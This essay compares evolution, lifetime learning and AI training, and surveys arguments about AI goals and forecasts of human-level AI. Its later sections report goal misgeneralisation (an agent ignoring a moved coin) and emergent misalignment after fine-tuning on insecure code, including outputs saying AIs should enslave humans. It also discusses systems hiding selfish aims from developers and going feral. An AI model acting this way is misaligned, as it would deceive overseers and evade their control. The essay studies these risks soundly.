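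Some ants may have a developmental memory. According to *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, researchers induced very large "supersoldiers" in several species of *Pheidole* ants in the laboratory, which suggests that the ants had kept an unused developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years. But the ants may have kept most of it because ordinary development still uses it. Szilágyi and colleagues make this point about old forms that reappear, such as the crocodile-like teeth of some mutant birds. Such a form may need only a few connections to reappear, in a network that selection maintains for other reasons.

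They also suggest that developmental memory helps explain how the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria evolved into about 700 species within 15,000 years. But these fish descend from two river lineages that interbred, and the interbreeding would have supplied many ready-made gene variants without any developmental memory.

Both examples also involve recovering old forms. For evolution to generalise, organisms must produce useful forms that selection has never favoured, and must do so more often because of the environments their ancestors lived in. Researchers could test this directly by evolving some populations of microbes in several related environments and others in a single one, then comparing how fast they adapt to a related environment that is new to both.

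Watson and colleagues extend the argument from gene networks to ecosystems, where selection acts on each species separately. They note that even particles joined by springs show the same feedback if the springs weaken under stress, because they gradually come to reflect the forces that have acted on them. Traces of the past are therefore easy to find, but it is much harder to show that they improve an organism's response to new conditions.

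### Learning that guides evolution

Animals also learn during their lives, and this can help selection find a design that it would otherwise almost never reach. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a version of this idea in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one combination of present and absent connections is useful. The landscape is as flat as it was for the pump that gives no water until all 20 choices are right, so selection cannot favour any organism until one is born with the whole combination. In a population of 1,000 with random genes, the chance of such a birth is about 0.1% per generation.

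Hinton and Nowlan gave each gene a third option. It could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it for the organism to set by learning. At the start, on average, half the genes left their connections open, a quarter fixed them correctly and a quarter fixed them wrongly. Each of the 1,000 organisms then had 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it hit on the right combination. Its fitness was

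1 + 19 × (trials left over ÷ 1,000)

An organism with even one connection fixed wrongly can never succeed. For the others, success depends on how many connections they have to learn.

| Connections left to learning, with the rest fixed correctly | Chance of success | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
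| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Learning turns the flat landscape into a slope. An organism with ten connections fixed correctly leaves more offspring than one with eight, because it usually learns the other ten within its lifetime. In a typical starting population, about three organisms have no wrong connections, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them learns the rest. If one does, its genes spread rapidly. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, wrongly fixed connections almost disappeared within a few dozen generations.

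Offspring inherited the genes that had made learning quick, not what their parents had learnt, so some connections that ancestors had to learn became fixed. Many others stayed open because, as the table shows, fixing the last five connections raises fitness by only about 3%.

Learning reduced the number of organisms needed in this simulation, but not the number of guesses. A generation of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each can make a million guesses, nearly as many as there are combinations. Without learning, each guess would require a new organism, so the population would need about a million organisms instead of tens of thousands. This difference matters a great deal if an animal can make a guess in a minute but takes a year to grow up.

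The result also depends on some generous assumptions. The organism has to recognise the right combination when it finds it, although it gets no feedback from partly correct ones. Each gene controls exactly one of the connections that the organism can learn. If each gene affected many connections, something that was easy to learn might take many mutations to fix genetically.

### Engineering by copying

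Contrasting evolution with engineers can also exaggerate how much of human design comes from foresight. The French philosopher Alain wrote in 1908 about the fishing boats of Brittany, whose builders copied existing boats. A badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it. Over many years, this selection could improve the boats even if no builder understood why one shape handled waves better than another.

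An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, published in 2019, produced the same effect in a laboratory. People adjusted the positions of weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. They worked in chains, and each person saw the previous person's last designs and how fast they were. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of why did not improve. Later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would win.

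Much engineering mixes copying and testing with explicit models. Before building their 1902 glider, the Wright brothers tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel. This was trial and selection, but a poor wing wasted only a few minutes and a piece of metal instead of causing a crash. Unlike natural selection, which leaves no record of failed variants, the brothers also recorded the lift and drag of each shape, so even a rejected wing helped them design the next one.

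A computer simulation lets an engineer try bad designs using even less time and material. Suppose her pump can improve only if she changes three of its twenty design choices together, and she doesn't know which three. There are 1,140 possible sets of three. If her model takes a minute to test each one, she can test them all in 19 hours and build only the best. This search is as blind as mutation, but it can cross a valley of worse designs because the designs in the model don't have to survive.

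An abstract rule can let her skip even this search. Doubling the speed of a centrifugal pump roughly doubles the flow and multiplies the power it needs by eight, so she can use this rule to choose a motor for a pump that nobody has built. The rule applies across a wide range of sizes and speeds because it describes how moving water behaves. The simulated insects, by contrast, could only combine familiar parts in new ways.

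Models fail where they leave something out. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge used an advanced theory of suspension bridges that let them go far beyond earlier designs, but their calculations treated wind as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind made it twist until it collapsed. Engineers learned only from the collapse what the theory had left out, and they have since tested scale models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

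Designers also sometimes choose not to cross a valley they can see. In 2011 Boeing considered a new short-haul airliner but chose instead to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. To make the engines fit, its engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. The result resembles the giraffe's nerve, since each version built on the last. But Boeing could have started again, and it compared the costs of both options before deciding.

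## Evolution, lifetime learning and the training of AI models

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms went through two searches, with learning in each life nested inside selection among genes. In humans, evolution is similarly the outer loop, a slow search that builds a learner, and a person's learning over one life is the inner loop.

Evolution, the outer loop, can store only a small amount of information in the genome compared with the number of connections in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. An adult brain is commonly estimated to have around a hundred trillion connections. The genome therefore has about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so it can't list them. It has to encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it in response to experience.

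The inner loop is also far faster. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes just two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection.

AI models also have something like two loops. Gradient descent sets a language model's parameters during training. After training, a user can put a few examples of an unfamiliar task in the prompt, and the model will often learn the task without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training might therefore correspond either to evolution or to learning within a person's lifetime, and people have drawn very different predictions from the two analogies.

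### Training as evolution

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares training to evolution and in-context learning to a human life. He starts with how training differs from a person's learning. Developers usually finish training a model before anyone uses it, whereas people never stop learning. A model reads several orders of magnitude more text than a person will. It needs a large dataset to learn a skill that a person could pick up from an explanation, and training on one skill can ruin another.

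Evolution has all these features. It is separate from the lifetime it prepares an organism for, it draws on billions of years of ancestors' experience, it is slow, and lineages lose old abilities, as ours lost the ability of our fish ancestors to breathe underwater. In-context learning, like a person's learning, is quick and needs only a few examples. Buckman also points out that selection follows the slope of fitness on average, just as gradient descent follows the slope of the error.

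Buckman admits that a model's parameters and the genome are poorly matched in size. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. One of Buckman's readers replied that the effective part of a model is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests, but it would have to be a thousand times smaller to match the genome. Buckman also concedes that a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby.

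In his interview with Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared how much a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores during training and during a conversation. Its parameters store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token of conversation, about 35 million times as much. The comparison supports Buckman less than it seems to, because the model can't learn 320 kilobytes from one token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the added memory holds calculations the model makes from the token and what it already knows.

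### Training as a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes instead compares the genome to code, evolution to the programmers who write it, a person's lifetime learning to training, and the adult to the trained model.

| In human beings | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
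| Evolution shapes the genome | Gradient descent sets the parameters | Engineers choose the code, the network's design and the rewards |
| A person learns | The model learns from its prompt | Gradient descent sets the parameters |
| An adult acts | The model answers in the light of its prompt | The trained model answers |

Byrnes argued against a forecast of how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a person. In that forecast, an automated search finds the intelligent algorithm, the search does most of the design work while people struggle to understand the result, and the algorithm then works without the search running. Byrnes thought any two of these predictions might come true together, but not all three.

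His main reason is that automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier fits this description, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Testing a learning algorithm, however, can take weeks on a supercomputer. The principles behind it are also simple enough for people to work out, and people invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

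Language models fit this account only in part. People designed gradient descent and the networks, but training produced the procedure by which a model learns from its prompt. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy described experiments in which a network received pairs of numbers in its prompt and learnt to fit a line to them. Researchers found something resembling gradient descent in the network's internal calculations. Training, an automated search, had therefore found a learning algorithm, though one that takes little compute to run.

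Byrnes considered GPT-3, an early large language model, and doubted that this sort of learning would be enough for AGI. People's brains keep changing while they think about a problem, and he expected AGI to need the same. Models with fixed parameters have since become much more capable, and Patel mentions one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This makes the forecast that Byrnes rejected look more plausible than it did in 2021, though it doesn't settle whether such models can reach AGI.

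### Why human abilities took off

Pope uses the comparison with lifetime learning to argue against the "sharp left turn". This is the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly go beyond anything training gave it, just as human abilities went beyond what evolution gave us once civilisation began.

Pope explains the human case by how much knowledge survives from one generation to the next. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but all of it is lost when that generation dies. Human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. In his account, this didn't require a sudden improvement in people's brains, only a way to keep some of what they learnt.

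AI developers put most of their computing into one big training run, rather than training millions of small learners for a billion steps each and then deleting them, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Researchers have tried training with two loops, but on a much smaller scale. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer one, and later work that got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

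A supporter of Buckman's view could object that in-context learning is deleted at the end of every conversation. But a conversation contains far less data than training does, which is the reverse of the proportions in evolution. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 million times as many as in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A system that kept good notes from one conversation to the next could build up knowledge, much as a culture does. But it would start with a large share of what people have written down, so it would have less to gain than the first humans who taught their children.

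Pope thinks AI could improve very quickly, for instance if AI systems did much of the research on AI. He objects only to citing human evolution as evidence for that possibility.

### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy takes a position between these two. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system a starting point for further learning. But he doesn't think it produces anything like an animal. A zebra can run after its mother a few minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in most of that skill. Language models, which Karpathy calls ghosts, get their skills by imitating documents that people have put on the internet.

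Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining gives a model both facts and the circuits it uses to learn and solve problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits, because he thinks models rely too much on what they have memorised. The zebra example also weakens Patel's objection somewhat, because a genome of 750 megabytes is too small to list neural connections but has plenty of room for instincts.

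Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects imitation as a starting point. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a learner has to act, see what happens and adjust. A language model learns what a person would say, but doesn't change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Sutton says nobody gives an animal examples of the right thing to do: "Squirrels don't go to school." He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

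Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Finding, killing and safely preparing a seal takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but regarded copying as a small addition to trial and error.

Karpathy and Sutton disagree about animals as much as about machines. Karpathy believes that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills such as throwing. Neither offers a measurement. For science and engineering, seal hunting seems a better guide than squirrels, because squirrels also have goals and learn by trial and error but don't build on what earlier squirrels discovered. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.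 In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, more than he seemed willing to concede to Patel.

Training an AI model resembles lifetime learning in that it changes the circuits that do the thinking, and does so after every batch of examples instead of once per generation. But like evolution, it can begin with something that has no abilities and end with something that learns. Whether a prediction based on evolution or lifetime learning also holds for training depends on which of these features it relies on.

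### From human motives to machine motives

The comparison with evolution has had the most influence in an argument about what goals AI systems will pursue. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his co-authors used it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* to illustrate how a search for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on it heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

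1. Natural selection favoured genes in our ancestors according to how well those genes spread, including through relatives who carried copies. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as food, sex, friends and happy children. These wants used to lead reliably to descendants. Now people can use contraception and have the sex without the descendants.
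3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the way that matters here. It keeps whatever scores well, whatever the system's reasons for doing it.
4. Training an AI system for some target may therefore produce a system that wants something else, which happened to go along with the target during training.
5. Nobody may notice until the system has options that it lacked in training. If it is very capable by then, it could do enormous harm.

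The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) attacks a shorter version of the argument, in which evolution is like a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), humans don't want to minimise that loss, and therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. This conclusion is much stronger than the fourth step above, which uses "may" rather than "will not".

### A concept our ancestors didn't have

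Nobody in the Stone Age had the idea of genetic fitness, so nobody could want it. Selection can't favour a motive that nobody in the population has, just as it couldn't thicken the rabbits' fur when they had all inherited the same thickness. A genome that made people care about fitness would also have had to give them an innate understanding of genes. Hunger requires much less innate knowledge, because people can see, smell and taste food.

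Hubinger and his co-authors had already noticed this difference. Early humans could not perceive DNA or how their actions affected their fitness, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed a very long description. Pope draws the stronger conclusion that people's failure to pursue genetic fitness is no evidence that AI systems will fail to pursue what their developers intend. The human failure had a specific cause that AI developers don't reproduce. A language model can explain genetic fitness and describe in detail what its developers would like it to do.

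But a system can understand an aim without having it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement. Someone can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and a model can learn to predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly. Similarly, many people today understand genetic fitness well, but hardly any have made it their goal.

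This reply is correct, but the human case gives it limited support. People learnt about fitness only after evolution had given them their motives, whereas a language model learns about honesty and kindness in pretraining, before its developers reward it for honest and kind answers. Because our ancestors had no concept of fitness, we can't tell from their history whether those rewards attach a model's behaviour to the concepts it already has.

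Lifetime learning, the comparison Pope prefers, isn't entirely comforting either. The brain's reward system strengthens whatever led to reward, yet most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a family member. They have come to care about people who were part of their rewarding experiences, and not about reward itself. This may encourage a developer who hopes that a model will care about the people it helps, but it is less encouraging for one who needs the model to pursue exactly the aim that the rewards were meant to teach.

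### How much feedback a designer can give

Natural selection constrained our ancestors' motives very little, because it acted on how many descendants they left, and any motive that produced descendants would do. AI developers can give models much more specific guidance. This is one of the main points in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, in which the optimist argues that feedback on billions of separate outputs leaves far less room for strange motives to develop.

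Her first example is that developers trained language models to predict the next token of ordinary text and, as far as anyone can tell, got next-token predictors rather than models that scheme to make the world's text easier to predict. Her second is a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where nine plus five is two. When they examined the network's internal workings, they found that it had learnt a general method for such sums.

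The pessimist replies that a result about arithmetic is evidence only about arithmetic. He adds that after training a model on prediction, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for seeming good to whoever is grading them. The optimist answers that developers often penalise a model for moving far from what it learnt in pretraining, so the reinforcement learning only steers abilities that came from imitating people.

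The strength of that answer depends on how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. When a model works for hours on a task and gets a single pass or fail at the end, the feedback is nearly as sparse as natural selection's. Many behaviours would pass, including some the developers would hate. The optimist's point therefore applies much better to pretraining than to training on long tasks.

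### Breeders and what they got

Selective breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is, because a breeder chooses both the selection criterion and the conditions in which the animals live. Breeding has given us loyal dogs and cows that produce a lot of milk. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that people describe these cases inconsistently. We say farmers bred cows for milk, although strictly speaking the cows that gave more milk had higher fitness. By the same standard, we should say selection shaped our ancestors for hunting, mating and making allies, and they did turn out to want those things.

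The pessimist can point to selective breeding that went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for living in small populations expected them to breed less, but the insects ate more of one another's larvae instead. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got hens that bullied their neighbours, and the neighbours laid fewer eggs.

The geneticist William Muir later solved the hens' problem by selecting whole cages that laid well together. After a few generations, far fewer hens died and they laid more eggs. The optimist hopes AI developers will do roughly the same by finding out what their rewards actually favour and then changing them. But the hens' attacks on each other were easy to see, whereas the argument from evolution is about motives that look fine until circumstances change.

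Breeding is a much cruder tool than gradient descent, and nobody could breed an animal that speaks fluent English. Breeders still produced friendly dogs, so AI developers might be able to do better with gradient descent. But dogs never became clever enough to do without their owners, so we don't know whether they would have stayed friendly if they had.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, also compare AI to domestic animals, but in reply to a different argument. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks claimed in 2023 that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection and will make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's three conditions may hold, but argue that a species is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and that its traits then depend on what those people want. Many dog breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't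 breed from them. Likewise, GPT-5 exists because people decided which systems to build and release, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems that went feral, copying themselves without human control, would be very dangerous.

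Their paper barely affects the argument about training, because it deals with selection over many generations of systems and not with what gradient descent does to one system. Deception is relevant to both subjects. A system that knew what its developers were looking for could hide its selfish aims and survive the selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. This answer works against Hendrycks but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think unwanted aims can arise during training.

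### Do people serve their genes after all?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also disputes the claim that people want the wrong things by evolution's standard. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and many want children for their own sake. Our other interests helped create industrial civilisation, and the human population then grew rapidly. The essay suggests that there might be fewer people today if some god had given our distant ancestors a stronger urge to reproduce.

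The growth of world population from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth that every genotype shares gives none of them an advantage. The essay openly treats the species as a whole, since the argument it attacks does the same, but natural selection favored genes that spread faster than their alternatives. A person who cared only about fitness in this sense would behave very differently from most people. A healthy man could often have many more children by donating sperm, with little sacrifice, yet very few men try to have as many as they can this way.

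The essay is right that human wants and genetic fitness are still closely related. Hunger, sexual desire and love of one's children tend to produce descendants. The human case therefore shows a partial mismatch, which grew when people invented technologies such as contraception. Anyone who uses it to predict that an AI system's aims will bear no resemblance to its training target is predicting a larger mismatch than the one found in humans.

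The essay's objection that evolution has no goals weakens the argument less, because the argument requires only a criterion that determines which genes spread, and fitness is one. The objection is correct, though, and it makes "misaligned with evolution" a metaphor.

### Differences that Yudkowsky and Soares accept

Yudkowsky and Soares list ways that gradient descent differs from natural selection and conclude that most of these differences make matters worse.

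Our ancestors lived in small groups and depended on one another, while AI models imitate text and solve problems that developers set. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think putting AI models in a simulated tribe would help them develop human values. Evolution might not produce anything like human values again, even if it restarted from primates. It hasn't done so in most animals. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

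They place more weight on the small size of the genome. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to achieve this was to make them good friends. Honesty may have a similar origin. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, and our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge this for themselves. Gradient descent is under much less pressure to find simple solutions. A model trained this way can store a vast number of separate patterns for what to say in which situation, with no guarantee that real honesty lies behind them.

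This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to emerge in AI because it emerged in us, but a weaker one to a developer who trains a model directly for kindness. The small genome is also one reason selection had to rely on crude stand-ins for fitness, such as a taste for sugar. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for a detailed representation of what its developers want, but also for many unwanted solutions. We can't learn from evolution which of these training will find, because the genome was too small to allow the same range of solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using only narrow biological analogies, and with care.

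### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that human beings prove a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. One example is enough to prove that this is possible, whatever the mechanism. Supporting the claim that AI training will fail in the same way requires evidence about how often such mismatches occur under gradient descent, how large they are and whether developers can correct them. One example from a different process provides very little of that evidence.

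The most direct experiments on trained models use a training environment in which the intended aim and a stand-in lead to the same behaviour, then test the model where they lead to different behaviour. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end. When the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

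The coin experiment supports the fourth step of the argument and also shows a remedy that natural selection doesn't have. The developers knew which aim they wanted, so they could add examples that distinguished it from the stand-in. That is harder when the aim is honesty and nobody has thought of all the stand-ins.

Other failures don't resemble anything in evolution, so the history of our species wouldn't have helped anyone predict them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code to use in a class.

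Evidence of this kind would support the stronger claim if mismatches became more common or better hidden as models grew more capable, or if correcting one mismatch reliably produced another. It would weaken the claim if more varied training made models pursue the intended aim in situations quite unlike their training, including when they had reason to think nobody was checking.

Behaviour alone may not reveal what a system is aiming for. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that our ancestors would have seemed to be spreading their genes successfully until technology gave them other options. The optimist thinks that aliens watching them could still have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun. The aliens would have had to study what people were after, because counting descendants wouldn't have shown it. For AI models, the counterpart is to look inside the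 network, as researchers did with the one that learnt modular arithmetic, and find out whether its decisions depend on the aim its developers intended or on something that was merely correlated with it.

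## Evolution as evidence in forecasts of machine intelligence

People also use evolution to forecast whether and when engineers will build a machine as intelligent as a person. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight.
2. Engineers are better than evolution at searching for designs.
3. Engineers can therefore produce human-level intelligence too, and in much less time.

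Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, gave an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He noted that octopuses and crows are both clever, although much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Since intelligence had evolved several times, he thought people could produce it "in short order". He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anybody built an aeroplane. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written two months later and revised in 1978, he added the general principle that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

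Flight shows that this principle leaves out timing. A Roman could have correctly argued from birds that aircraft were possible, about nineteen centuries before anyone built one. Moravec based his own dates on computer hardware. He estimated that the machines of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that the gap could close within ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

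The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more cautious version in *The Singularity* (2010). His second premise is that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce it "before long", by which he means within centuries. He thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers also considers the objection that evolution may have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes evolution needed extraordinary luck has to deny that it produced intelligence in this way. This makes the argument tidier, but our existence alone no longer establishes the first premise.

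### Better at some problems

Turing expected an experimenter to outpace natural selection, and in many cases engineers have. Carl Shulman's slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution and comparatively easy for us. But nobody has built a robot that can survive and reproduce in the wild as mice can, and knowing that evolution produced mice hasn't made the problem easy for engineers.

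The second premise is true of some problems and false, at least so far, of others, and a list of successes doesn't show which kind of problem intelligence is. A thinking designer's advantage also depends on the feedback she gets. With a pump that gave no water until every choice was right, she could at best halve the number of trials. If most half-finished designs for a mind do nothing useful, engineers may have a similarly small advantage.

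In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument, because she would expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early criticism from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, warns that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much processing power. It also rejects the inference from animals' use of neural networks to the conclusion that machines should use them, because engineers can use some designs that could never have evolved. Neural networks did turn out to work very well, but their success doesn't make the inference sound, since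 the same reasoning would have led aircraft builders to use flapping wings.

Shulman's slides suggest a weaker use of evolution, as an upper bound on the effort needed to produce intelligence. If blind search produced something with a certain amount of effort, a better search shouldn't need more. The argument assumes only that engineers are no worse than evolution at designing minds. It also requires an accurate estimate of how much effort evolution needed, and an estimate based on our own planet may be misleading.

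### A lucky planet would look the same

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, such algorithms are so rare that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. In both cases, everyone who asks which possibility is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because other planets have nobody to ask. This bias in what observers can see is called an observation selection effect.

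The same problem doesn't arise for sonar, because creatures that can think about evolution could easily live on a planet without bats or dolphins. If sonar evolves on only 1% of planets with civilisations, we had a 1% chance of finding it on ours, whereas if it evolves on all of them, we were certain to find it. Finding it here therefore multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by a hundred.

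The conclusion we should draw about intelligence depends on how a person should reason from her own existence, which philosophers dispute. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman wakes in one of the rooms, knowing all this. She might reason by either of two rules.

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** she reasons as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class.
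- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** she also treats her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Under SSA, waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. If she then sees that her room number is ten or lower, she should strongly suspect heads, because everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred would be if it landed tails. Under SIA, waking up already favours tails by a hundred to one, and seeing a low room number brings her back to even odds.

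| Probability of heads | Before she sees her room number | After she sees that it is ten or lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

All evolved intelligent beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it is easy or hard to evolve. If we apply SSA to planets and take these beings as the reference class, our existence is therefore no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it is easy, because the easy hypothesis implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. That would far outweigh everything else we knew, even if the rest favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one.

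Shulman and Bostrom think SIA might favour evolution of intermediate difficulty over the easiest kind, though still far easier than the hard hypothesis claims. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's history, few observers would find themselves on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce it. And if intelligence were common nearby, aliens might have settled the Earth before we evolved.

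SIA is suspect because it can settle a question in biology by counting observers, almost regardless of the fossil evidence. It also has the strange implication that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this, but anyone who doesn't has to look for evidence that the selection effect can't produce.

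### Crows and octopuses

Intelligence must have evolved once among any observer's own ancestors, but other branches of the tree of life needn't have produced clever animals. Luck on our own branch therefore can't explain convergent evolution, in which the same ability evolves independently on several branches.

Elephants last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago, crows about 300 million and octopuses at least 560 million. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use from that starting point. Moravec describes one that pulled the cork out of a sunken fishbowl to get at a lobster. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

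These animals are good evidence that evolving a crow's intelligence from a worm's nervous system doesn't take astronomical luck. They are much weaker evidence about what happened earlier. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The shared ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made clever descendants possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

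A lucky external event could also have helped several lineages evolve intelligence. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs cleared the way for both clever birds and clever mammals, then crows and elephants aren't independent cases of intelligence evolving. Octopuses would be harder to explain this way.

Crows also don't show that the last stage in the evolution of human-level intelligence was easy. That level has appeared only once, and a crow's brain may work in a way that evolution couldn't extend that far. The absence of a second species like us may not mean that the last stage was hard, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. Humans now occupy the place in nature that such a species would need, and no other human species survives.

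### What the timing rules out

The date when humans appeared also limits the ways luck could have produced us. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. Nearly all planets fail to complete them, but among the few that succeed, the chance of having finished by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If n is large, the last step therefore usually happens near the end of the planet's habitable period.

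The Earth should stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so intelligence appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. If intelligence required n very unlikely steps, and all of them occurred within that period, the chance that the last occurred at least this early is about 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as ours |
| --- | --- |
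| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this model, and the economist Robin Hanson developed it. On this model, our history can't have included hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

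But the model limits the number of unlikely steps without limiting how unlikely each one was. A step with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the date when humans evolved as well as a step with one chance in a thousand.

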